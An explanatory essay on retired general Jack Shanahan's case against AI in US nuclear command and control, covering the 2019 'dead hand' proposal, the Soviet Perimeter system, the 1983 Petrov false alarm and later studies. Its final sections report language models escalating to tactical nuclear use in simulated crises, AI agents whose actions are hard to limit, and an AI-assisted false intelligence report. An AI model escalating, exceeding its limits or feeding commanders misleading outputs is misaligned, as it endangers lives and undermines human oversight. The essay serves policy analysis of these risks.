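# Jack Shanahan's opposition to AI in nuclear command, control and communications

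## Nuclear command and the 2019 proposal to automate it

Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first operational artificial intelligence (AI) program and then its central AI office. In September 2019 he told an intelligence conference at Georgetown University that the United States did not need a "dead hand", meaning a system that would order nuclear retaliation automatically or nearly so. Breaking Defense reported the remark in *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Shanahan was responding to an article from the month before, in which two specialists in nuclear strategy had suggested that the country might have to build such a system with AI.

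Shanahan spent 36 years in the Air Force, in flying, intelligence, policy and command posts, according to the biographical note *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*. He was the founding director of Project Maven, which the Defense Department set up in 2017 to use AI in collecting and analyzing intelligence. He then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which worked to spread AI across the department, and retired from that post in 2020. He is now an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

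### From a warning to an order

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes two terms that people often conflate. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of presidential authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority.

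US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the nuclear forces. Planning is writing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring is gathering and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making is the review and consultation when leaders consider using a weapon. Force direction is carrying out their decisions, which includes launching weapons, disabling them or stopping an operation. A proposal to "automate NC3" could therefore concern anything from maintenance schedules to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and much of the argument over AI depends on which function a writer has in mind.

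In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American system, which separate programs have built piece by piece since the 1950s. They describe an "always/never" requirement for the whole system, under which the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without such an order. The two requirements are in tension, because anything that makes retaliation more certain after an attack has killed the president also creates a way to launch weapons without the president.

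If another country launches missiles at the United States, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missiles in flight. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, explain that the system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat, so a fault in one satellite should not trigger an alert. The alert goes to command posts such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other sources.

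*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the series of conference calls that follows. In the first calls, participants assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and discuss possible responses. The calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. An aide who is always near the president carries a briefcase containing the war plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses from prepared strike plans or options that planners have adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command center and Strategic Command turn his choice into a short encrypted order, called an emergency action message, and send it by satellite, radio, and aircraft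 whose long trailing antennas can reach submerged submarines. Crews check that the message is genuine, and at least two people must act on it.

Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an attack from another continent. The president can order retaliation on warning, after the first detonations, or after the whole strike has landed, and the United States deliberately leaves its adversaries uncertain which he would choose. Short warning puts the most pressure on a president who intends to launch before the missiles arrive. If he is prepared to wait, he or a successor must survive, along with enough weapons and enough of the communications network to retaliate.

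Computers already do much of the work along this path. Saltini and colleagues list software that merges sensor data and characterizes a threat, tracks force readiness, lays out options and their consequences, and composes the launch message once a person has decided. The 2019 article questioned whether people should continue to make that decision.

### The Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union had a similar but sharper worry, because its command system was so centralized that a strike on the leadership could have left the missiles intact with nobody able to order their launch. In response, it built Perimeter, which Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand. Accounts agree that in the final stage, command rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. They disagree about how much the system left for people to do.

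*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave the more alarming version. Blair, a scholar of nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated their main points. By his account, the general staff, the highest military body, activates Perimeter in a crisis by sending a radio station a message that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. The station can then act alone. Its equipment monitors for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detects both, it forms a launch order and transmits it to sites as far as 600 miles away, where command rockets launch automatically and signal directly to the missiles for half an hour, bypassing the local crews. A small team at the station has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but the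 rest is automatic. Blair traced these steps in an exercise in November 1984, when a rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

A later book chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, describes the same rockets but with more human involvement in launching them. It says the original plan included an automatic mode, in which the rockets would launch if the supreme commander had activated Perimeter early and no order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners abandoned this mode because they feared nobody could halt the process once it had begun, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed it. Instead, a person at the central command center or a reserve one has to give the order. Officers there may do so without the supreme commander only if their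 equipment confirms that they have lost contact with him, detectors record nuclear explosions on national territory, and he gave preliminary authorization earlier in the crisis.

The chapter is the more careful of the two, but it is hardly an independent check, since according to its notes almost no information is public and its picture comes largely from a later book of Blair's. Other accounts conflict. The journalist Nicholas Thompson's 2009 account, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarizes it, ends with one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers. RAND, the research institute, describes an automated system that can launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. Some of this conflict is only a difference in wording, because a system that can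 launch without national leaders may still need a lieutenant colonel to act. In every version someone has to switch the system on first, and in most a few people are still involved at the end. Outsiders do not know whether those people were free to refuse.

Perimeter probably still exists. Johnson notes in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that a commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational, but that its capabilities are unknown. According to *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, the Russian press reported that the system had been modernized, based on a November 2018 interview with Viktor Yesin, who had headed the staff of those forces in the 1990s. Blair wrote that the Russians kept it on combat alert at all times. Thompson's understanding, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), was that it was not on hair-trigger alert.

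The United States dealt with the same danger mainly by delegating authority. From the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, Blair wrote, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost touch with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. The United States also had a command rocket, which Cortino and Murphy date to 1961, to broadcast launch codes when nothing else could, but officers would have made the decision to launch.

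### Lowther and McGiffin's argument

On August 16, 2019, the national security website War on the Rocks published *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), which argued for going further. Adam Lowther taught deterrence strategy and directed research at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute. Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel with 17 years in the nuclear forces, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

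They start from deterrence, arguing that an adversary holds back because it believes the United States will detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out. Each step takes time, and the time available has been shrinking, which they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. A land-based intercontinental missile needs about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched one about 15. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate of perhaps six minutes from launch to impact for a hypersonic cruise missile, whose engine drives it at five times the speed of sound or more all the way to its target.

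Newer weapons also leave less time to respond because they delay detection. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which are launched on a ballistic missile and then glide through the atmosphere, can maneuver to hide their target until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take indirect routes, and a Russian firm has marketed a launcher that looks like a shipping container. Lowther and McGiffin feared that an attacker would use such missiles first against the NC3 system. If American leaders could no longer count on detecting an attack, deciding on a response and directing it in time, an adversary might conclude that a surprise attack was worth the risk. The existing modernization plan, which replaced old missiles and radios with new ones, would not restore the lost minutes.

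Much of the article's urgency comes from the six-minute figure. This is a flight time, so the president would have only the time left after detection and assessment. At five times the speed of sound, or about a mile a second, a missile would cover some 350 miles in six minutes, which suggests a launch from a submarine, ship or aircraft off the coast rather than a silo in Russia. Lowther and McGiffin described hypersonic cruise missiles as still in development in 2019, whereas stealthy subsonic ones were already in service. Cortino and Murphy, writing in 2026, also expect hypersonic weapons to cut decision time greatly.

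Lowther and McGiffin then consider three alternatives that need no AI. One is to build forces that could absorb a surprise attack and then retaliate, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and rails instead of in silos. The United States would have to accept the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of the leadership, along with damage to the arsenal and to NC3. It would also have to scrap a modernization plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Another is to invest in intelligence that reveals preparations for an attack, and to strike first when it does. They call this policy "antithetical to American values", but add that it might be preferable to the destruction of American society.

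The remaining conventional option is to copy what other countries are doing to the United States and station fast or stealthy missiles close to their borders and coasts until they agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin believe this is how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about. They admit that fear of surprise attack can itself be destabilizing, and that a single holdout, such as China, could turn the policy into a race for the ability to strike first.

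The 2019 proposal's fourth option is an AI-based NC3 system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, select the appropriate response from those the president had approved, and direct the forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin insisted that their proposal differs from Perimeter, and it does. Perimeter is designed to launch a massive salvo after it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leaders, who may be dead or cut off. The American system would act while enemy weapons were still in flight, possibly with the president alive and reachable, and it would have to identify the type of attack to select the response. The president would authorize that response in advance, through a standing instruction for a category of attack. An error in missile warning could be enough to trigger the American system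 by mistake, whereas a fault would have to mimic both nuclear detonations and a break in communications to trigger Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin do not say whether the president could stop the system once it had begun.

The 2019 proposal is inconsistent about how much it would hand over to a machine. The passage on predetermined responses leaves detection, choice and direction to the machine, but the later discussion of the technology is more modest. It cites a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for reasoning about how events fit together, as an example of how such a system might work. But it also notes that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, and that nuclear war offers no such practice. A general system that learns might therefore be far harder to design than a narrow one, and AI is "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack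 and matching it to a planned option. In that role, AI might ease the time pressure "to a small degree", but a president with six minutes at most would still face a fundamental problem. This second version is decision support, software that informs a choice and leaves a person to make it. It is much easier to defend than the first version, but it does much less to solve the problem the proposal began with.

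The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States "may need" an automated system. They call AI "no panacea", say that its failures are numerous, and do not dismiss the fear that designers might lose control of what they build. They close by saying that their primary concern is to make both supporters and opponents of nuclear modernization face the loss of decision time, not whether the country builds such a system, takes one of the other options or finds another path. The title drew the replies, first from O'Brien (2019) in *Whither Skynet?* on September 11, and two weeks later from Shanahan, the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI.

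## Why Shanahan would keep the launch decision human

Jason Matheny, the director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed Shanahan on stage at the university's Kalaris Intelligence Conference on September 25, 2019. Breaking Defense quoted Shanahan telling the audience that they would find no stronger proponent of AI across the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause", which was nuclear command and control. He had read the article calling for an American dead hand, and his immediate answer was "No. We do not." His center had no part in the NC3 modernization that was then beginning.

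The headline over that report, "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control", is broader than Shanahan's quoted words. He rejected automatic retaliation outright but only paused over the rest of the field, which includes both maintenance and missile warning. Other accounts of the interview do not clarify his view. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Real Minds Gather to Discuss Artificial Intelligence at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference* (2019) and The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown Research Centers Host AI Conference* (2019) cover his remarks on data, ethics and the center's early projects without mentioning nuclear weapons. CSET's conference page points to a livestream recording. Klare's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (2020) repeats the sentences quoted by Breaking Defense, which do not show whether Shanahan would have accepted AI in missile warning in 2019.

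Shanahan supported military AI in general, and nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to bring it in at all. "We will use artificial intelligence in our weapons systems," he said, to gain an advantage, save lives and help deter war. His center had started with predicting helicopter engine failures and mapping natural disasters, and it planned to move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the next year. According to Breaking Defense, people would make the final decision to use lethal force there too.

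### An immature technology and a human decision

Shanahan gave two reasons for keeping the launch decision human. One was "the immaturity of technology today", which meant the military needed a lot of time to test and evaluate it. The other was that launching nuclear weapons is "the ultimate human decision that needs to be made". If engineers built a system that passed every test, only the second reason would still apply.

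In 2019 Shanahan was confident that the department could use experiments, simulation and wargames to learn what a system could and could not do, as it had with every earlier technology. But he also told the Georgetown audience that finding, cleaning and labeling data was 80 percent of the challenge in training AI models, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. Almost no such data exists for nuclear war. Klare notes that the only combat examples are the two bombs dropped on Japan, and that no wargame can accurately predict how leaders would behave in a real crisis.

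By 2025 Shanahan had come close to the same view. He wrote that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. If so, better AI would not remove his worry that the technology is immature, because no test could show that it was ready.

Both reasons appear in the 2025 article, but Shanahan's case for human launch authority now rests mainly on the one that does not depend on AI's current flaws. He still calls large language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He also expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work, and he says people will always be fallible. But he still concludes that the decision to launch "must remain a distinctly human responsibility".

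### The 1983 false alarm

Critics of automated launch often cite September 26, 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before, according to the National Park Service's profile of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

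According to Physics Today, Stanislav Petrov doubted the missile warning because he thought the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles, and because he distrusted the satellite system. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Suppose a system of the kind Lowther and McGiffin described had received the same data, and the president had already approved a response to a five-missile attack. The system would have registered five launches and matched them to that scenario using "its own assessment of the inbound threat". Lowther and McGiffin do not specify how much confirmation it would need before sending the order. If satellite data were enough, it would have launched nuclear weapons because of a reflection. If it had to wait for radar confirmation, it would not have launched, because radar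 would have shown no missiles.

When a missile takes half an hour to arrive, there is time to wait for radar, but a president also has time to decide. In the six-minute attack that motivates the proposal, waiting for a second sensor could use up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. The safeguard therefore works best in slower attacks, where automation is least necessary.

A designer could also turn Petrov's first thought into a rule to ignore very small salvos, but an adversary who learned the threshold would stay below it. Lowther and McGiffin could hardly accept that rule, because they fear that a few stealthy missiles might cripple NC3 ahead of the main attack.

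Software can assign a low probability to an alarm and wait for more evidence, so Klare goes too far when he concludes from the episode that machines are incapable of doubts like Petrov's. It is harder to give software the grounds for doubt, because designers have to foresee them or find examples from which a program can learn them, whereas Petrov could use whatever he knew about satellites and how a war would probably start.

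O'Brien expects the data in a real crisis to be even worse. An adversary has a strong incentive to flood American sensors with misleading signals before fighting starts, and to attack the sensors and communications networks once it does. By contrast, players of Go, the board game that the 2019 proposal mentions, always know where every piece is.

Nuclear attacks are also so rare that even an accurate warning system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on any given day the chance of an attack is one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is one in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of real attacks. Over 100 million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 9 percent of its alarms (99 out of 1,099) would be real.

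Better detection hardly helps, since even a system that caught every attack would raise the chance that an alarm is real to only 9.1 percent. Cutting false alarms to one in 100 million days would raise it to 99 percent. A crisis in which the daily chance of attack was one in 1,000 would have the same effect, provided false alarms stayed as rare as before. How much to trust an alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack already was, which a missile-warning sensor does not measure.

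The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount in *Out of the Loop* that the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness, and that this bias contributed to a nuclear scare later in 1983. An automatic launch system that took its starting estimate from VRYAN would have given the satellite alarm more weight than Petrov did.

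Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their faults are independent. At the assumed rate, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days. But faults can also arise downstream of the sensors. In 1979, according to the National Security Archive, computers at several American headquarters mistakenly showed 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. The United States prepared its nuclear bombers for launch before radar and satellite reports revealed the mistake.

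The 1983 case does not prove that a person is the best safeguard, because another officer might have passed the warning on, though even that might not have led to a launch. According to RallyPoint, Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. The episode is strong evidence against a system that would act on one unconfirmed warning, but weaker evidence against one with much better confirmation, so the technology's immaturity cannot by itself justify a permanent rule.

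### Judgment and accountability

To argue for a permanent rule, Shanahan lists abilities that he says machines cannot replicate, from "deductive and causal reasoning" to moral judgment. The claim about deduction was already doubtful when he made it. A year earlier, AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had solved the hardest problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows deductively from what came before, accepted AlphaProof's solution. In 2026, AI systems proved new theorems.

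Shanahan could fairly reply that a mathematician starts from agreed premises, while a president has to judge whether a premise, such as a satellite report, is true. But his argument would then depend on other items on his list, such as common sense and contextual understanding, and AI could develop those abilities too. The same applies to moral judgment if it means an ability to give good answers to moral questions.

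His word "responsibility" suggests the argument that somebody should answer for a decision to kill millions of people, and that a machine cannot, however capable it is. O'Brien supports this with a line from a 1970s IBM training document: because nobody can hold a computer accountable, it must never make a management decision.

Lowther and McGiffin could answer that their system meets the demand for an accountable person, because the president approves every response beforehand. He would be accountable for the result, as he is for any other standing order. Accountability might mean little after a nuclear war anyway, with few courts or voters left to enforce it.

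Under their system, no person would judge whether a particular warning justified retaliation. One of O'Brien's own alternatives shows why that judgment matters. He suggests sending missile submarines to sea with a "Letter of Last Resort", sealed instructions from the head of government in case an attack destroys the leadership. The letter is also a decision made in advance, but a captain has to satisfy himself that such an attack has happened, and he can refuse to act.

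This version of the argument does not depend on the claim about deduction. Nor does it require people to be more reliable than machines, which Shanahan does not claim. In a note, he warns that people can also err by dismissing a machine's contribution in favor of gut instinct, with equally calamitous results. But the argument does require the person to have a real chance to judge. A president with a few minutes and a menu of strike options may have very little chance to do so, which gives anyone who values human judgment a reason to want forces that can survive an attack and need not be launched immediately.

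### The case for automation

Lowther (2019) answered his critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, nine days after Shanahan spoke. He complained that they had misrepresented the proposal as a plan to let an Amazon Echo make nuclear decisions, when AI was only one of four options. He warned that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies that "current leaders confidently suggest will never happen". That description fits Shanahan, though Lowther does not name him.

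Lowther acknowledged the limits of AI in 2019 but did not agree that they would necessarily exist "one, five, or ten years hence". Seven years later, he looks right about the pace of progress. That progress weakens the argument that AI is too immature, but not the argument about human judgment.

He also objected that skeptics demand perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias. In his view, layers of safeguards rather than faultless individuals have prevented nuclear miscalculation, and any AI would need such layers too. The 1983 case partly supports him, if Petrov was one check among several. But checks take time, and the proposal was meant to save time. If one check were a person who had to approve the launch, the system would become decision support.

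Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the 2019 article might be right about the problem but wrong about the solution, because it underestimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophic mistake. O'Brien disputed both. He wrote that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile on a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning even if they cannot tell where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but not a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could surprise Washington, but that danger dates from the Cold War.

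If leaders need more time, O'Brien would give it to them through mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Lowther replied that the new weapons do pose a substantial threat to NC3, but he did not address the points about speed and range.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a different argument for automation, which concerns the credibility of nuclear threats. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. In theory, a leader who hands the decision to a machine makes the threat more believable by giving up some of the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

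The respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects NATO's action. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

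In September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the British public. Automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by 12.3 percentage points. With automation, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 percent without it. Automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 points. In a second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, they dropped the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the red line was no longer statistically significant.

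The smallest sample is the most informative because the people in it are closer to such decisions. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without it, which was not a significant difference. They also did not see a significantly higher risk of accidents with automation. But automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line.

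Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain how an automated system would behave, or may have thought that such an unusual threat would make backing down easier to justify. The journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Their later summary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), calls the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

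The results suggest that keeping the decision human may make a country's nuclear threats less credible, though probably only slightly for the United States. The experiment concerns an aggressor that threatens to use nuclear weapons first. The 2019 proposal aimed to deter a nuclear attack on the American homeland, and a president's threat to retaliate for such an attack is much easier to believe. An automated threat may also work partly because of the fear of an accident, in which case a country would gain credibility by accepting the danger that Shanahan wanted to avoid. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems. For nuclear-armed states, they consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection against an adversary that builds them.

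### AI short of the launch decision

Critics of the dead hand still saw many uses for AI. O'Brien gives an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963. During the crisis, military leaders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that warheads might already be there. Software that linked such reports could have helped those leaders, and O'Brien wanted AI to aid decisions in this way without making them.

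In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) of the think tank Technology for Global Security looked for possible uses of AI across NC3. They identified about 99 component systems from public sources and, after interviewing experts, judged about 39 percent of them plausible candidates for deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from data. The candidates included signal processing and submarine communications, which are far removed from launch decisions.

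The extrapolated figure of more than 93 systems across NC3 matches the highest available count of components, 240. The lowest count, 107, would give about 42 systems. No designer had reported plans to use deep learning in these systems.

Reiner and Wehsener also asked whether errors would compound as many such systems passed information upward, and what would happen to the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. If both sensors relied on similar software, they could fail together, and the protection in the illustration above depends on their failing independently.

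The Pentagon has moved slowly on AI in nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense (2025) described the area as still off-limits while the military experimented with AI in everything from contract documents to global operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat", although work continued on some, such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

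## How AI away from the launch decision can shape it

Shanahan argued in *Arms Control Today* in September 2025 that a president can keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still base a decision on information that AI has distorted. He considers automated launch a grave danger, but thinks experts understand it well and governments could prohibit it fairly easily. He sees a subtler danger in "false confidence" in what leaders are told. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them or could. AI in any of these might affect a nuclear decision even if it has no role in ordering a launch.

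### The four pathways

Shanahan begins with errors that cascade between linked systems. A flawed model, or one that an adversary has tampered with, passes a wrong output to a second system, which uses it as if it were correct and passes it on. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, makes people less likely to catch the error, especially when they are rushed and stressed. Several models working together may also produce results that nobody programmed, which he calls emergent behavior. This last concern was a prediction, since he knew of no evidence that anyone had fielded a truly self-learning system.

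AI in adjacent systems, such as surveillance sensors and conventional weapons, can produce the same errors, but nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI was involved. One of Shanahan's examples is the computer vision software in Project Maven, which he once ran. Keeping such systems apart from nuclear decisions is difficult. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, the journalist Michael Hirsh (2025) reported that experts said decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation were becoming harder to separate from conventional ones. The Pentagon has since used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp.

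Shanahan thinks large language models arguably pose a more immediate risk, even though they seem more remote from nuclear weapons. Federal agencies were already trying them out in 2025. An analyst might use one to summarize an adversary's politics, and the summary might end up in an assessment that nuclear planners rely on, with no mention that a model wrote it. If someone asked a model directly about nuclear use, it would have little real history to draw on.

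AI agents are programs that take actions to pursue a goal, often without a person approving each step. Shanahan expected the military to adopt them because businesses were adopting them quickly. He thinks it is much harder to enforce limits on an agent's actions than to direct it toward a task, and he leaves open whether agents could ever be safe in nuclear command.

### From a sensor to a briefing

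A hypothetical case shows how these pathways could combine. During a standoff between the United States and another nuclear power, a satellite photographs six water trucks parked under netting on a forest road. A computer vision model labels them as mobile missile launchers with 70 percent confidence. A second program, which merges reports from many sensors onto one map, keeps the label but drops the confidence figure. An AI agent that schedules surveillance flights then sends a drone to the area. The same vision model mislabels the trucks in the drone's pictures too, so the map now shows two sightings.

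An intelligence officer with 200 reports to read might ask a language model for a one-page summary. According to the summary, multiple sources show the adversary dispersing its launchers, which a country might do to prepare an attack or to protect them from one. The officer checks the summary against the map and finds that they match, but nobody looks at the photographs. That evening an adviser tells the president that the adversary is probably readying its nuclear forces. No machine has recommended a launch, and only the president can order one, but he is weighing his options believing that the other side has moved first.

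Suppose officials had put the chance of a dispersal at 10 percent, and a reported sighting is four times as likely if the launchers really have dispersed. One sighting should raise the estimate to about 31 percent. Two independent sightings would raise it to 64 percent, and three to 88 percent. But the two sightings here come from one model that fails in the same way each time, and the summary only repeats them. An officer who counts them as three independent pieces of evidence will put the chance at 88 percent when it should be about 31 percent.

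The two-sensor rule for missile warning would not help, because nobody has reported a missile in flight. Human analysts have made mistakes like this since aerial photography began, and Shanahan concedes that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before. But many offices can use the same model, so its error can look like agreement among them.

### AI that finds submarines and mobile launchers

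AI that works well could also make a crisis more dangerous. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, so a country that has them can expect to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Shanahan warns that if an adversary could reliably track them with AI, the country might lose that confidence and be tempted to strike first. This would undermine strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear state sees reason to change its forces out of fear that an adversary will use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Automating the launch process as well would increase the temptation to strike first.

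An attacker would need to find nearly all of a country's nuclear forces at once. If the country had ten submarines at sea and an adversary had an independent 90 percent chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all ten would be about 35 percent. A single surviving submarine could do terrible damage. But a breakthrough in detection might work against all ten at once. The country also has to act on what it fears the adversary can do, which it may badly overestimate. It could respond by building more weapons instead of striking first, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns of such an arms race.

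In a note, Shanahan answers an objection based on the strategist Colin Gray's 1980 argument that stability can survive rapid and unpredictable technological change if rivals keep a tolerable military balance. Shanahan replies that neither side can judge the balance well, because AI is unproven in war and American and Chinese leaders have made inflated claims about it. His reply is a good reason to doubt that competition will produce stability soon, but it is weaker evidence that AI will make submarines easy to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also treats second-strike forces as the deciding factor, which suggests that a country can limit the danger by keeping those forces hard to destroy, whatever AI its rivals adopt.

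### What Shanahan added in 2026

Shanahan returned to the subject at an Arms Control Association event in Washington on September 11, 2026. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said that a year of relentless progress in AI had made the risks worse. He thought the most consequential risks might come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", speeding up decisions and, increasingly, taking actions on people's behalf. In 2025, he had treated military AI agents as highly likely but still to come.

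He also singled out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. He said they increase automation bias, which he described as undue confidence in machine outputs, and also introduce epistemic capture, which he called "more insidious and potentially more dangerous". The available experiments measure only automation bias, so they cannot show whether epistemic capture is more dangerous.

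### How strong the evidence is

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training would help, although a president and his advisers may be among those who know only a little. Identifying aircraft in a survey is also very different from judging an adversary's intentions during a crisis.

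A smaller experiment, *AI nuclear integration*, came closer to nuclear warning by putting 113 participants in a situation like Petrov's in 1983. An AI system indicated that an attack was likely, but warning data they could read themselves suggested otherwise. The researcher concluded that the results support the worry that automation bias could make AI destabilizing even with a person in charge. The participants were not trained officers, and nothing was at stake for them. But in one respect their task was easier than that of the president in Shanahan's invented case, because they knew the advice came from AI and had other evidence to compare it with, and the president has neither advantage.

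In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for use on or near the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The widely quoted 95 percent figure does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of their decisions. If a game had 30 decisions and each carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, about 96 percent of games would include at least one use.

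Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University also had five commercial language models play strategic decision-makers, and Hirsh reports that she found a disturbing pattern. These games show how some models behave as national leaders, a role no government has given them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes this objection to the King's College study. It argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch, but that AI will still make war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. The games are relevant to Shanahan's argument if staff use similar models for advice. A model that escalates readily when it plays a leader might also recommend escalation, though the games cannot show whether a president would take that advice.

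A real incident better illustrates how false information travels. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report was prepared with AI's help, and US forces came close to boarding the ship, according to The Straits Times' summary of CNN's story, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

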